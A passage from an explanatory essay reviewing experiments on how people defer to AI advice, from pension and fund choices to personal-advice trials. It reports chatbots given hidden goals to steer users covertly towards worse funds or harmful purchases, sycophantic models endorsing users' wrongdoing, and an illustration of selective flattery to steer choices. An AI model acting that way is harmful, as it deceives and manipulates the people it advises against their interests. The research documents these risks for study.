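| On request, in an experiment that repeated the payment rule at every question | No | 32% | 2% |
| On request, in the same experiment | Yes | 41% | 8% |
| Automatically | No | 35% | 1% |
| Automatically | Yes | 39% | 7% |

Without money at stake, people with AI got 9.2 per cent of the questions right, compared with 27.5 per cent for people without it. Yet in the one experiment that measured confidence, people with AI rated their confidence at 75.9 out of 100, compared with 29.6 for people without it.

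Trusting an adviser can be sensible even when the advice turns out to be wrong, because it depends on what one can know at the time. Marcoccia and colleagues argue that people cannot have been delegating sensibly because the advice was usually wrong, but this doesn't follow, since the participants had little way of knowing that these questions were unusually hard for the AI. Anyone used to chatbots that answer film trivia correctly has a reason to accept the next answer. Newer models, including GPT-5.5, were often right on all but the hardest question.

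The drop in correct answers is better evidence of excessive deference, because some people must have given up answers they knew or could have worked out. The payment rule also provides a test, because under it people should answer only if they think they are more likely to be right than wrong. In the experiment that repeated the rule at every question, people with AI and money at stake got 16 per cent of the questions right, declined 8 per cent and got the other 76 per cent wrong. Under the payment rule, they would have lost an average of about 36 cents over six questions, compared with about 3 cents for people without AI.

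Money did make people more cautious. In the same experiment, they asked for advice on an average of 4.5 of the six questions when money was at stake and 5.3 when it wasn't. In the experiment with automatic advice, money doubled the share of correct answers among people who saw the AI's suggestions, from 7 to 14 per cent. It remains untested whether people are just as likely to stop admitting ignorance when the AI is usually right, though answering would then mostly be sensible.

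### Following advice on a pension

Film trivia has right answers, but the best job for Ana depends partly on what she wants. The pension experiment by Choi and colleagues is closer to her situation. In it, 400 South Korean employees divided a hypothetical pension among eleven investment products, then saw an AI's recommendation and could revise their choices. They could earn a bonus of up to 30,000 won, roughly $20, depending on how their investments performed in a computer simulation.

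Each participant saw one of two recommendations, assigned at random. The aggressive one put 30 per cent of the money into a single very risky product, while the cautious one spread the money over ten products. Two OpenAI models, both current in 2024, had produced the recommendations from identical information. The participants knew only that the advice came from an AI system.

After seeing the advice, 81 per cent of people changed their portfolios, and 95 per cent of those moved towards the recommendation. The average weight of advice was 0.51 among people who made changes, or 0.41 if everyone else counts as zero.

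These weights may overstate the AI's influence, because some people would have changed their minds just from looking at the table again. Portfolios even moved slightly closer to the recommendation that people had not seen. Comparing people randomly assigned to different advice solves this problem. Choi and colleagues placed every portfolio on a line, with the cautious recommendation at 0 and the aggressive one at 1. People who saw the aggressive advice ended up 0.37 further along the line than people who saw the cautious advice, so the two groups' portfolios differed by about 37 per cent as much as the recommendations did.

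The aggressive recommendation raised the share of money in high-risk products by about 14 percentage points and the expected return by 1.2 percentage points a year, which is a large effect for one piece of non-binding advice. It also raised the risk, and people's returns were not detectably better relative to that risk. An employer or bank that chose which of the two models to offer would therefore influence how much risk its clients bore, even if it never intended to steer them.

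The carry-over was 41 per cent with a short explanation and 32 per cent without one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. If people were moving because the AI gave them good reasons, we would expect the explanations to have a larger effect, although they were brief and fairly general.

The sensible-weight formula can't show whether people moved too far, because nobody knows the right portfolio for each of them. Neither recommendation considered the person's tolerance for risk, so someone who disliked risk and saw the aggressive recommendation may have been wise to ignore most of it.

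### Do people have to like AI to follow it?

In experiments at City St George's, University of London, most participants said they preferred human advisers, but advice from an AI changed their investment decisions just as much. More than 1,250 people stated their preference, then made decisions with real gains and losses, which they could adjust after receiving recommendations from a randomly assigned human or AI adviser. A Ukrainian news report, Ракурс's *Неприязнь до штучного інтелекту не зменшує його впливу на людей*, describes the results, which appeared in *Personality and Social Psychology Bulletin* in 2026.

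The work seems to have developed from research at the same university, which Musso and Kappes (2023) presented as a poster. In one experiment, 138 people played an investment game for 32 rounds, and in another, 578 people played for 26 rounds. Participants received either human or AI advice. The City researchers compare the gap between preference and influence to learning styles, where a student may prefer watching videos but learn more from reading.

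Random assignment matters here because people outside the laboratory often choose their adviser. Dislike of AI may stop them from asking it for advice but have little effect on how much they change their judgment once they hear that advice. Shaw and Nave's results partly support this distinction, since participants who trusted AI more also consulted it more often. If dislike mainly stops people from asking, it offers little protection against advice they didn't request, such as a summary at the top of a search page or an evening message about a clinic.

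Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, found almost the reverse combination. Their participants decided how to split a possible lottery prize of £97 between themselves and a malaria charity. Some first discussed the decision with GPT-5.5, some discussed it with another participant, and the rest received no advice. People rated the AI as much more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, by roughly 0.9 standard deviations. Yet average donations were £25.80 after talking to the AI, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 without advice, and none of the differences was statistically significant.

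People could have followed the AI's advice and still produced this result, because the AI and human advisers recommended similar amounts. When advisers suggested an amount, the average was £36.70 for the AI and £35.90 for the humans. The comparison with people who got no advice is more informative but imprecise. By a rough calculation from the published figures, the effect of talking to the AI could have been anywhere from a £10 decrease in the average donation to a £1 increase.

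The AI also exerted little pressure. It affirmed what the person was inclined to do in 87 per cent of conversations, compared with 47 per cent for human advisers. When the researchers put the decision to the same model outside a conversation, it gave the full £97 to charity all 20 times. With a real user, it shifted towards that person's view, so users had less independent advice to defer to. Chatbots can influence people when they favour one option. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, found that a chatbot could draw people towards a strictly worse investment fund, and many participants in a UK trial of personal advice reported following a chatbot's recommendations.

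### Does it matter how much the machine seems to know?

If people follow machines because they think the machines are better informed, they should follow a machine's advice more closely when they are told it is more expert. The cleanest test is to keep the advice the same and change only the description of its source.

In 2021, Yoyo Tsung-Yu Hou and Malte Jung produced algorithm appreciation in one experiment and algorithm aversion in another by changing only how they described a human and an algorithm. How competent each adviser seemed helped explain the results. Much of the older dispute therefore seems to come from studies comparing algorithms with different kinds of people. An algorithm may seem more competent than a random stranger but less competent than a recognised expert, so the same person can show appreciation in one study and aversion in another.

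Gertjan Verdickt and Francesco Stradi showed 3,600 Americans forecasts of the S&P 500 share index from human analysts, AI or a combination of the two. According to Scoop's *Do Investors Trust AI For Stock Market Predictions?*, people believed the human analysts most and the AI least, and calling the AI "ChatGPT" did not increase their trust. People who understood AI better trusted it more. MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *AI Financial Advisors and the Surprising Ways We Put Trust in AI* describes separate research in which participants consistently rated human financial advisers as more competent than AI ones.

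It is harder to explain why the AI label reduced influence in the forecasting study but made no difference in the City experiments. Perhaps people who receive many recommendations in a row come to judge the advice itself and pay less attention to its source.

Other results suggest that people's beliefs about expertise affect how far they follow a machine, but much less than they should. In an experiment at the University of California, Merced, participants controlled a simulated armed drone. They saw eight pictures for less than a second each, marked as friend or enemy, then had to remember how one of them was marked. After each choice, a robot agreed or disagreed at random. Murray reports in *Study Shows People Place Too Much Trust in AI* that the researchers had told participants the robots had limited abilities and could be wrong. When the robot disagreed, participants still changed their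 minds about two-thirds of the time. Their accuracy fell from about 70 per cent to about 50 per cent.

Random advice contains no information, so it deserves no weight. But the participants didn't know it was random, and switching when they were only guessing didn't lower their chance of being right. Still, if they were right 70 per cent of the time on their own, switching so often made sense only if they thought the robot was right more often than that, despite the warning. A comparison group told that the robot was highly accurate would show how much the warning reduced the robot's influence.

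Choi and colleagues cite a more direct result from a 2026 study by Balakrishnan and co-workers. People in the study combined their own forecasts with an algorithm's, and the weight they gave the algorithm depended only weakly on how informative each forecast was. This weak dependence matters more than whether people defer too much or too little on average. Someone who gives every machine a weight of about a half will follow an excellent one too little and a useless one far too much. The owner of a mediocre assistant benefits from this habit, because Ana will give its advice more weight than it deserves even if no one has shown that it is good.

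People who thought better of the AI's advice tended to follow it more, as deference would predict, though these differences between individuals are weaker evidence. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, a person whose trust in AI was one standard deviation higher had about 3.5 times the odds of adopting a wrong answer after consulting the chatbot. In the pension experiment, 27 per cent of participants thought their original portfolio had both a higher expected return and a lower risk than the AI's, but only 3 per cent had such a portfolio. Those who wrongly believed this moved about 14 per cent of the way to the recommendation, compared with 26 per cent for everyone else. However, the researchers asked about this belief after people had made their final choice, so some who had ignored the advice may have been justifying themselves.

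People also follow advisers for reasons unrelated to expertise. PsyPost's *Simple anthropomorphism can make an AI advisor as trusted as a romantic partner* describes experiments in which people were more likely to take investment advice from a romantic partner, with or without help from AI, than from an AI alone. Feeling that the adviser cared about their financial well-being influenced them more than confidence in the adviser's analysis. An assistant that remembers Ana's bad nights might gain influence by seeming to care, even if she doubts it knows much about clinics.

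Together, the experiments support a weaker claim than Harari's. People give more weight to sources that seem competent, but they also follow machines that nobody has presented as superior, and they usually keep some of their own view. None of the experiments varied how much the machine was said to know about the particular person, which is the kind of knowledge Harari thinks will give algorithms their authority.

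### Would people let a machine decide?

People are more wary of letting a machine decide for them than of taking its advice, which they can refuse. In nine studies published in 2018, Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray found that people disliked the idea of machines making moral decisions in driving, law, medicine and war, even when the decisions turned out well. This aversion was hard to remove, though some changes showed some promise, including limiting the machine to an advisory role and making it seem more expert.

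Survey answers about AI in government depend heavily on the choice offered. In a 2021 survey by IE University in Madrid, 51 per cent of Europeans favoured cutting the number of national parliamentarians and giving those seats to an AI with access to voters' data. Support reached 66 per cent in Spain, while 69 per cent of people in Britain were opposed. Respondents could express annoyance with politicians without consequence, since nobody was about to carry out the proposal.

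A 2020 experiment by Christopher Starke and Marco Lünich distinguishes more clearly between AI giving advice and AI making decisions. They asked 572 people to judge decisions in the European Union made by politicians, by an AI alone or by both together. Participants tended to regard the AI deciding alone as illegitimate. They rated the mixed arrangement about as highly as politicians alone for the quality of its process and results, though not for how much say it gave citizens. These studies are several years old, and opinions may have changed as AI has improved.

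European law draws a similar line between advising and deciding. *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (2025) points to Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, which promotes human intervention in automated decisions, and Article 14 of the AI Act, which requires that humans be able to oversee high-risk systems. But a right to intervene achieves little if the person who has it accepts the machine's answer nearly every time.

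Voters have not had the chance to give parliamentary seats to AI, so there is almost no behaviour to compare with what they say about the idea. Where researchers can make such a comparison, general attitudes to AI predict behaviour badly. The City participants' preference for humans didn't reduce the influence of AI on their investments. Ракурс adds that attitudes to AI are worsening in Britain and the United States while more people turn to it for advice on subjects from homework to relationships. Young people dislike AI more than older people do, yet use it more. Trust in the tool itself predicts behaviour better, at least in Shaw and Nave's experiments, where people's trust predicted both whether they consulted the chatbot and whether they accepted its mistakes. A survey in which most people refuse to let AI govern them is therefore weak evidence that they will resist its recommendations.

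## Do people act on AI advice in their own lives?

Many people take their worries and decisions to AI. Between May and August 2026, the polling firm Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital surveyed 15,925 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. Infobae's *Un tercio de los jóvenes de 15 a 22 años usa chatbots* (2026) reports that 68 per cent had asked AI for advice. Pplware's *Amigos reais ou virtuais?* specifies that the question was about a worry or a decision and that 68 per cent is the median of the countries' figures. In 14 of the countries, Gallup recruited people online without random selection, so the true figure could be quite different, particularly if people who use the internet heavily were more likely to take part.

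The market research firm Opinium polled 2,000 British adults in July 2026 for the price-comparison company Uswitch (2026). About 42 per cent, or 837 people, had used AI for advice. PhillyVoice's *Young adults who use AI for mental health* (2026) describes a study of Americans aged 18 to 24, in which 34.1 per cent had used a chatbot for help with their mental health and 27 per cent had done so in the past month.

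Personal matters make up a small part of what people discuss with chatbots. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, cite an analysis of 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations in which 1.9 per cent of messages were about relationships or personal reflection. This is consistent with the surveys, because at that rate someone who sends 50 messages a week sends about one on these subjects, enough to count as having asked for advice. Questions about health or a career may also fall under "practical guidance", the largest category at 28.8 per cent.

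### The UK AI Security Institute trial

To find out whether people act on advice, researchers have to contact them again later. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) did this in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, a randomised trial led by the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. They recruited a representative sample of 2,302 people in the UK. Each person chose to discuss health, careers or relationships and answered questions about that topic. The researchers then randomly assigned participants to one of nine groups for a 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o.

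In eight of the groups, people discussed a problem in their chosen subject. These groups covered every combination of three features: whether the model's instructions stressed safety, whether the model was told to give advice that people could readily act on, and whether it had the person's data. The ninth group talked about hobbies and interests. The researchers told all participants that the advice came from a language model and to treat it with caution. Two to three weeks later, about 95 per cent of the participants answered a second survey about whether they had followed the advice.

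Luettgau and colleagues have since enlarged the trial, and the main result held with more people and newer models. 山下's *AIに人生相談、約8割が言われた通り行動 でも幸福度上がらず 英研究機関が6000人調査* (2026) and ぱふぅ家のホームページ's *AIに人生相談した結果？* (2026), both in Japanese, describe the revised paper of August 2026.

| | First version | Revision |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 2,302 | 6,474 |
| Models | GPT-4o | GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B, Gemini 3 Pro |
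| Said they followed advice on a personal problem | 75.6% | 74.6–79.3%, depending on the group |
| Said they followed advice after talking about hobbies | 59.5% | 55.4% |
| Said they followed advice on a very severe problem | 62% | 64% |
| Said they followed high-stakes advice | Over 60% | Over 65% |

In the first version, personal data was the only one of the three features that reliably made a difference. When the model had the data, 77.7 per cent of people said they had followed its advice, compared with 73.6 per cent when it didn't. The difference was about four percentage points, with a plausible range of 0.2 to 8. More frequent advice doesn't seem to explain it, because the model made about the same number of suggestions for a given length of conversation either way.

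Neither Japanese account reports the effect of personal data in the enlarged trial, but the range in the table limits how large it could have been. ぱふぅ家のホームページ explains that the range covers the eight advice groups. If the lowest group was at 74.6 per cent and the highest at 79.3, the four groups with personal data averaged at most 4.7 points above the four without. That limit is consistent with an effect as large as the original one and also with no effect.

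The four-point effect is also weak evidence about Ana's assistant. The model had demographic facts and questionnaire answers, not three years of bank records, and people in the other groups could tell it whatever they liked about themselves during the 20 minutes. Luettgau and colleagues suggest that the effect could be larger for chatbots that remember dozens or hundreds of conversations. Experiments on persuasion have tested other kinds of personal data.

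### What counts as following advice?

Many of the three-quarters of users who followed the chatbot's advice might have done the same things without it. The researchers could not tell how many, because the trial had no group of people with the same problems who received no advice about them.

The hobby group can't serve as a no-advice control, because GPT-4o gave it advice too, at about 0.4 suggestions per exchange. The 16-point difference in the first version is therefore a difference in how often people followed two kinds of advice. People with back pain or a difficult boss may have had more reason to act than people who had been talking about gardening.

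The hobby group's figure is surprisingly high, which suggests the question was easy to say yes to. A 20-minute conversation may contain many suggestions, and someone who tries one of them can truthfully say they followed the advice. Others may have misremembered or wanted to please the researchers. Luettgau and colleagues acknowledge both risks, and nobody checked what people had done. If these problems affected all the groups equally, the gap between them would still be real, but the 75 per cent figure would be too high.

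Much of the advice may also have been easy to follow, such as going to bed earlier or sending a friend a message. The researchers had a language model rate how consequential, irreversible and time-consuming each recommendation was. People were about as likely to follow high-stakes advice as low-stakes advice. Luettgau and colleagues find this worrying, since a sensible person would presumably be more careful when the stakes are higher. But the researchers hadn't assigned the stakes at random, and they note that most participants raised relatively low-stakes issues. Advice counted as high-stakes only relative to the rest of these conversations, few of which probably involved decisions like selling a house or leaving a marriage. In the revision, people were slightly less likely to follow advice on more serious matters, according to ぱふぅ家のホームページ.

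People were more likely to follow advice that had surprised them. This suggests that the chatbot had some real influence, because surprising advice is less likely to be something they were going to do anyway. But this, too, is only a correlation, and surprising advice may simply be easier to remember two weeks later.

A better test of steering would randomly give people with the same problem one of two sensible but different recommendations, as the South Korean pension experiment did with hypothetical money. Nobody seems to have done this with people's own careers or relationships, perhaps partly because it is hard to justify choosing advice about someone's marriage at random.

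### Did the advice make people better off?

Well-being rose immediately after the conversations, though less among people who had discussed a problem than among those who had discussed a hobby. By the follow-up, the groups no longer differed, and 山下 reports that well-being had returned to its original level in both. The revision found the same pattern with all three models. Personal data also made a small difference here. In the first version, people whose chatbot had their data reported slightly higher well-being at the follow-up than people whose chatbot didn't, but no higher than the hobby group.

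People who said they had followed the advice improved more than people who hadn't. But the same was true of advice about hobbies, so people who are ready to change something may tend both to act and to feel better. About 6 to 8 per cent of participants in each group got noticeably worse on short questionnaires about depression and anxiety, again with no difference between the groups.

This trial is a problem for Harari's idea that people come to trust machines because they see the results. Its participants followed a chatbot's advice after a single conversation, and the researchers detected no lasting benefit. The advice may still have been useful, since a questionnaire about general well-being could miss a cured backache, and a person who changes jobs may not feel the benefit within three weeks.

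Other studies have found that a chatbot's effect on mood is short-lived or uncertain. *Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence* (2025) found that people felt better after talking to a chatbot than after writing in a journal, but did not establish whether the effect would last. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) followed people for a month and found that chatbots designed to seek a relationship with the user improved mood temporarily but did not improve long-term well-being. Feeling better right after a conversation may be enough to bring someone back for more advice, even without a lasting benefit.

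People who ask a chatbot may also ask other people less. Zhao and colleagues randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. Those who stopped for two weeks became less lonely than the others, and were still less lonely two weeks after they resumed using AI. They also met more people in person. Most participants had used AI mainly for productivity, and some said they had asked other people for help with tasks they would otherwise have given to AI. If Ana asks her assistant instead of a friend who once worked at the clinic, she loses an independent source who could have told her about the night shifts.

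### Distorted judgement in real conversations

Surveys and trials depend on what people report about themselves. Researchers at Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, and the University of Toronto instead analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude for signs of what they call *disempowerment* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026, *Who's in Charge?*). The Indian news site ABP Live explains this as the AI having so much influence over a user's beliefs, values or decisions that it affects the user's own thinking.

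The study counts a chatbot confirming a conspiracy theory that the user believes as one example of a distortion of reality. ABP Live reports signs of such distortion in about one conversation in 1,300. In about one in 6,000, the user seemed at risk of being led into a wrong action, such as one that goes against their own values. Milder signs appeared in about one conversation in 50 to 70.

These figures measure potential harm. Sharma and colleagues found cases in which users appeared to send messages Claude had written for them, such as a message to a partner, word for word. But it is hard to tell from a transcript whether a message expressed what the user wanted to say, or whether the user later regretted sending it. If Ana asks Claude for a resignation letter and sends it unchanged, she may have let Claude's judgement replace her own, or she may just dislike writing letters. ABP Live notes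 that some people willingly hand over their decisions, and that the risks were greater among people who were in an emotional crisis or who repeatedly relied on the chatbot for personal decisions.

The low rates don't conflict with the high rates in the British trial. Someone who follows Claude's advice to see a doctor about a cough would count as having followed advice, but the visit wouldn't be a distorted action. The study also included conversations on every subject, many of which offered little to distort. Sharma and colleagues found much higher rates in personal areas such as relationships and lifestyle, where people ask for the kind of advice the trial examined.

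The potential for disempowerment became more common over time, and users gave higher ratings to conversations that had more of it. Both findings are more troubling than the overall rates. A company that trains its chatbot to earn good ratings could therefore make the problem worse without intending to, much as a recommender scored on viewing time might learn to change people's tastes.

### Advice that agrees with the person asking

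People may like these conversations partly because the chatbot takes their side. In a study published in *Science* in March 2026, Myra Cheng and colleagues at Stanford examined *sycophancy*, the tendency of chatbots to flatter users and agree with them. According to HealthDay's *Want A Bootlicking Yes Man?* (2026), the researchers tested 11 models, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek, on more than 3,000 general requests for advice. They added 2,000 questions based on posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. They chose posts where other users had agreed that the writer was in the wrong.

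Stanford University (2026) reports that on these two sets of questions, the models endorsed the user's position 49 per cent more often than humans did. On a third set, about harmful, deceitful or illegal behaviour, they endorsed it 47 per cent of the time. One Reddit user had left bags of rubbish hanging from a tree in a park that had no bins. The most popular reply was that visitors were supposed to take their rubbish home, whereas GPT-4o praised the user's intention to clean up and blamed the park. But strangers on a forum for judging people are a severe standard, and many friends would probably have responded more like GPT-4o.

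Cheng and colleagues had more than 2,400 participants discuss personal conflicts with either a sycophantic chatbot or one that wasn't. After talking to the sycophantic one, people were more convinced they were in the right and less willing to apologise or make amends. They also trusted it more and were more inclined to use it again. Dan Jurafsky, the study's senior researcher, told reporters that users know chatbots flatter them but don't realise that the flattery makes them more self-centred and dogmatic about morals.

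This complicates the idea of steering, because someone who steers another person chooses the direction, while a chatbot that agrees with everyone pushes each person further the way they already lean. Suppose that after a quarrel with their manager, Ana is 60 per cent likely to resign and her colleague Bruno is 40 per cent likely. A flattering assistant tells each of them that their instinct is right, which raises Ana's chance of resigning to 75 per cent and lowers Bruno's to 25 per cent. The average is still 50 per cent, so an owner who wanted nurses to resign and join the clinic would have gained nothing, even though both people moved by 15 points.

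But the owner could gain a lot by having the assistant flatter selectively. If it agrees with Ana and stays neutral with Bruno, the chances are 75 and 40 per cent, and the average rises to 57.5. The owner wouldn't need a sophisticated model of either nurse, because people who ask for advice often reveal which way they are leaning. Selective agreement would also be hard to notice, because Ana would hear only that she was right and Bruno would get a balanced answer.

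Even without selection, the flattery serves one aim a company has for all its users, which is to bring them back. A sycophantic chatbot may therefore steer people towards consulting it again, while leaving them to follow their own inclinations in the decisions they ask about.

Chatbots may have become less sycophantic since Cheng and colleagues tested them, though the evidence is mixed. Anthropic's study of its own users, which HuffPost Greece reported in December 2026, found flattering replies in 8 per cent of women's conversations and 2.6 per cent of men's in the spring. By September, the figures had fallen to 1 and 0.5 per cent. But GPT-5.5 still affirmed most people's inclinations in the charity experiment. A chatbot is also less likely to be sycophantic if it first converts the user's statement into a question, according to a UK AI Security Institute working paper mentioned in Fortune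 (2026). Ana might therefore do better to ask whether the clinic is a good employer than to say she is thinking of working there.

### Does moral advice need good reasons?

People might accept an AI's moral advice because its reasons convince them or because they assume its judgment is better than their own. *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) reports three studies of everyday dilemmas designed to distinguish these two explanations. In the first, participants rated human advisers as more trustworthy than language models but were equally persuaded by both, much like the investors in the City St George's experiments. In the second, participants talked to a real language model, and how far it persuaded them did not depend on its past performance or on how trustworthy they judged it.

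In the last study, the model gave good reasons for its recommendation, obviously absurd reasons or none. Advice with good reasons was no more persuasive than advice with none, and absurd reasons may have made it less persuasive. *Tailored to you* (2026) states the result more strongly, describing the rate at which people adopted badly justified advice as low. Landes and colleagues conclude that people judge each answer separately and accept it if it seems good enough.

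If that is right, people check advice for obvious nonsense and accept most of the rest. That check would protect Ana from an assistant that recommended the clinic because its logo was blue, but it would do little against one that gave her true, sensible reasons and left out the fee. Good reasons might still matter more in an unfamiliar dilemma, because in an everyday one, such as whether to break a promise to a friend, most people can supply the reasons themselves once they hear the recommendation.

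The finding about past performance is harder to reconcile with Harari's account, in which a machine earns authority by being right repeatedly. But it is often unclear what being right would mean in moral questions, so people may learn less from a good record there than in navigation or medicine.

People don't always want an adviser who agrees with their decision. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) measured the values of 121 people with a questionnaire, then showed them three AI advisers in each of eight dilemmas. In one dilemma, a parent must choose between a promotion and more time with the children. For a parent who puts family first, one adviser recommended keeping the family time because being present is how you care for children. Another gave the same recommendation but argued that saying no would leave the parent free for a bigger offer later.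 The third recommended the promotion, arguing that the extra money was a way of caring for the family.

Participants most often said they would rather consult the adviser that appealed to their values but recommended the opposite decision. It received 40 per cent of the choices, about eight points more than the adviser that matched both their values and the decision, and ten more than the one that matched only the decision. Perhaps people seek advice partly to hear the best case for the option they are inclined to reject. But Park and colleagues inferred each person's preferred decision from a questionnaire rather than asking directly, so some participants who seemed to welcome disagreement may already have favoured the option that adviser recommended.

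Whatever the reason, the result would interest an owner who wanted to steer people's choices. An assistant that knows Ana cares most about her family could argue that the clinic's higher pay would let her do more for them, and she might prefer it to one that simply agreed with her. But people can consult an adviser without obeying it, and participants became warier as the AI's role grew. When Park and colleagues described new tasks, participants rejected all three advisers 12 per cent of the time if the AI would only be consulted, and 38 per cent of the time if it would act on their behalf.

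## Can an AI adviser lead people to choices that are bad for them?

People who move part of the way towards every recommendation will follow slanted advice as readily as honest advice, at least until they notice the slant. If w is the weight they give the advice and the adviser shifts its recommendation by an amount b, then

final choice = (1 − w) × own choice + w × (honest advice + b)

so the shift changes the average choice by w × b.

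Suppose Ana and her fellow nurses would each put 10 per cent of their savings into a fund run by a partner of the assistant's owner, and honest advice would be to invest the same share. The assistant recommends 25 per cent instead. If the nurses give its advice a weight of 0.4, about the average in the South Korean pension experiment, they will move 40 per cent of the way from 10 to 25 and invest 16 per cent. If a thousand nurses have $10,000 each in savings, the fund receives an extra $600,000.

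An adviser with a good record gains more from the same slant. If a year of accurate advice about taxes and bus routes raised the weight to 0.8, the nurses would move 12 points instead of 6. The machine in the trust game similarly made large repayments at first and kept the money later.

The owner's main risk is that a larger slant is easier to notice. Suppose the weight nurses give the advice starts at 0.8 and falls by 0.02 for every point of slant. A slant of b points then moves them by (0.8 − 0.02b) × b points. The largest shift is 8 points, when b is 20, while a slant of 40 points has no effect because everyone ignores the advice. These numbers are invented, but they show why the harm depends heavily on how quickly people become suspicious.

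### A choice with a wrong answer

Moving someone's savings into a particular fund doesn't necessarily harm them, so to show harm, researchers need a choice in which one option is worse for everybody. Greubel and colleagues built one from two index funds with different fees. They recruited 4,198 people online in April and May 2026 and included 3,700 in the final sample, with 2,300 acting as investors and the rest as advisers or banks.

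In each of six periods, an investor received 100 units of experimental money and put a fixed amount, x, into a fund. Both funds tracked the same invented index. Fund A took 2 units from each payment and 9 per cent of the final value, while fund B took 6 units and 3 per cent. If G stands for the growth of the index over the six periods, the investor ended up with

fund A: (x − 2) × 0.91 × G

fund B: (x − 6) × 0.97 × G

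Both funds' final amounts are multiplied by the same G, so for any given sum paid in, the same fund is better whatever the market does and however much risk the investor likes. For an investor who pays in 50 units, A gives 43.68 × G and B gives 42.68 × G. For one who pays in 90 units, B is better, giving 81.48 × G against 80.08 × G for A. The two funds give equal amounts when the investor pays in about 66.7 units.

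Investors fixed x before they saw the exact fees, then chose a fund alone or after a chat. The chatbot, GPT-5 mini, had instructions to steer them subtly towards a randomly picked fund and never to reveal this. When the researchers asked the same model neutrally which fund was better, it was right 99 per cent of the time. The human advisers earned £2.50 if the investor chose the fund they had to promote.

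| Adviser | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted it | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted the worse one |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 87.2% | 34.4% |
| Chatbot provided by a bank with an interest | 90.0% | 35.2% |
| Paid adviser without relevant training | 80.1% | 48.8% |
| Paid professional financial adviser | 82.2% | 38.4% |

Without advice, 63.7 per cent chose the better fund. The neutral chatbot raised that share by about 24 percentage points when it promoted the better fund and lowered it by 29 when it promoted the worse one.

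The researchers ran the groups one after another instead of assigning people to them at random, and the groups differed somewhat in age, occupation and region of origin. Adjusting for such differences changed the results little. The 53-point gap between the neutral chatbot's two results is more reliable, because the researchers randomized which fund it promoted.

Untrained human advisers shifted people's choices less, with a gap of 31 points. Professional advisers came closer to the chatbots, and the two did not differ reliably when promoting the worse fund. Only 200 investors had a professional adviser, so this comparison is imprecise.

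University of Bayreuth's *How AI Influences Financial Decisions* (2026) concludes that AI can talk financially capable people out of good decisions. Among people who invested large amounts, 88 per cent chose the right fund without advice, but only about 48 per cent did so when a chatbot promoted the worse one. These investors tended to have higher financial literacy, but their success without advice may have owed less to skill than it seems. Fund B, the right choice for them, had the lower management fee, which is the kind of fee people are used to comparing. Among small investors, 72 per cent also chose B, although it was the wrong fund for them. Many people in both groups may simply have picked the fund with the lower management fee, in which case a chatbot promoting fund A only had to undermine that rule of thumb.

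The small investors also gained the most from honest help. Only 28 per cent of them chose the better fund on their own, compared with 74 per cent when the neutral chatbot promoted it and 86 per cent when the bank's chatbot did.

### Did it help to know that the bank had an interest?

Investors who used the bank's chatbot knew that another participant, playing the bank, would receive a bonus that depended on which fund they chose. Knowing this made no detectable difference to the chatbot's influence. The experiment could have missed a protective effect of up to about nine points, but an effect of that size would not undo most of the 29-point loss.

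The warning was vague, though. Investors didn't learn which fund would earn the bank its bonus, and the chatbot promoted the better fund about half the time, so they had reason to be suspicious but didn't know which way to correct. More specific warnings may not help much either. Greubel and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Salvi and colleagues in which explicitly disclosing sponsorship did not significantly reduce how well a chatbot sold sponsored products.

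### How did the chatbot persuade people?

The chatbot did this in short conversations. Investors most often sent a single message, and the chatbot was told to answer in no more than three short sentences. It discussed the funds' fees in 91 per cent of conversations, compared with 81 per cent for human advisers. Each fund was cheaper on one of its two fees, so an adviser could argue truthfully for the worse fund by stressing the fee on which it was cheaper.

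Advisers succeeded more often when they made a clear recommendation, but chatbots and humans made one at similar rates. Neither the kinds of argument they used nor measures of style, such as how analytical or readable the text was, explained why the chatbots did better.

The researchers then had GPT-5 mini rate each transcript's persuasiveness from 1 to 9. The chatbots averaged 6.2 and the humans 4.7. Adjusting for these ratings reduced the difference in success from 12.2 points to 2.2, or to 6.3 when the analysis also included the measures of style. We learn little about the cause from this, because a rating of persuasiveness mostly restates what needs explaining. GPT-5 mini had also written the chatbots' messages, though using Claude Haiku 4.5 as the rater gave similar results. Investors knew whether they were talking to a machine, so their beliefs about AI may explain some of the difference.

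### Does a chatbot need manipulative tactics?

The Bayreuth chatbot received a goal but no instructions on how to persuade people. Two other studies compared similar chatbots with ones instructed in how to manipulate people, and found that the instructions usually made little difference.

Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, asked 233 people to imagine themselves in three situations. Some imagined buying products, such as a fitness tracker or a weight-loss medicine, and others imagined emotional problems, such as a quarrel with a close friend. Each situation had four options, one of which the researchers considered best and three harmful. The harmful products included one that might not exist, one over the buyer's budget and one with a subscription that made it expensive in the long run.

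People rated four options, talked to one of three versions of GPT-4o for at least ten turns, and then rated the options again. The first version was meant to help them. The second had a hidden goal of getting them to prefer a particular harmful option, which earned it 100 points. Either of the other two options earned it 50, and the best option earned it none. The third version had the same goal and a list of manipulation strategies from psychology.

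When the adviser had only the hidden goal, people switched to a harmful option in about 61 per cent of the purchases and 42 per cent of the emotional problems. When it also had the list of strategies, the figures were 60 and 42 per cent. With the helpful version, they were 28 per cent for purchases (36 per cent according to the paper's abstract) and 13 per cent for emotional problems.

The results for purchases are easier to interpret because the scenario specified the buyer's needs and budget. In the emotional problems, the harmful options included venting one's feelings without trying to solve the problem. That may be poor advice on average, but unlike choosing the worse fund, it isn't a mistake for everyone.

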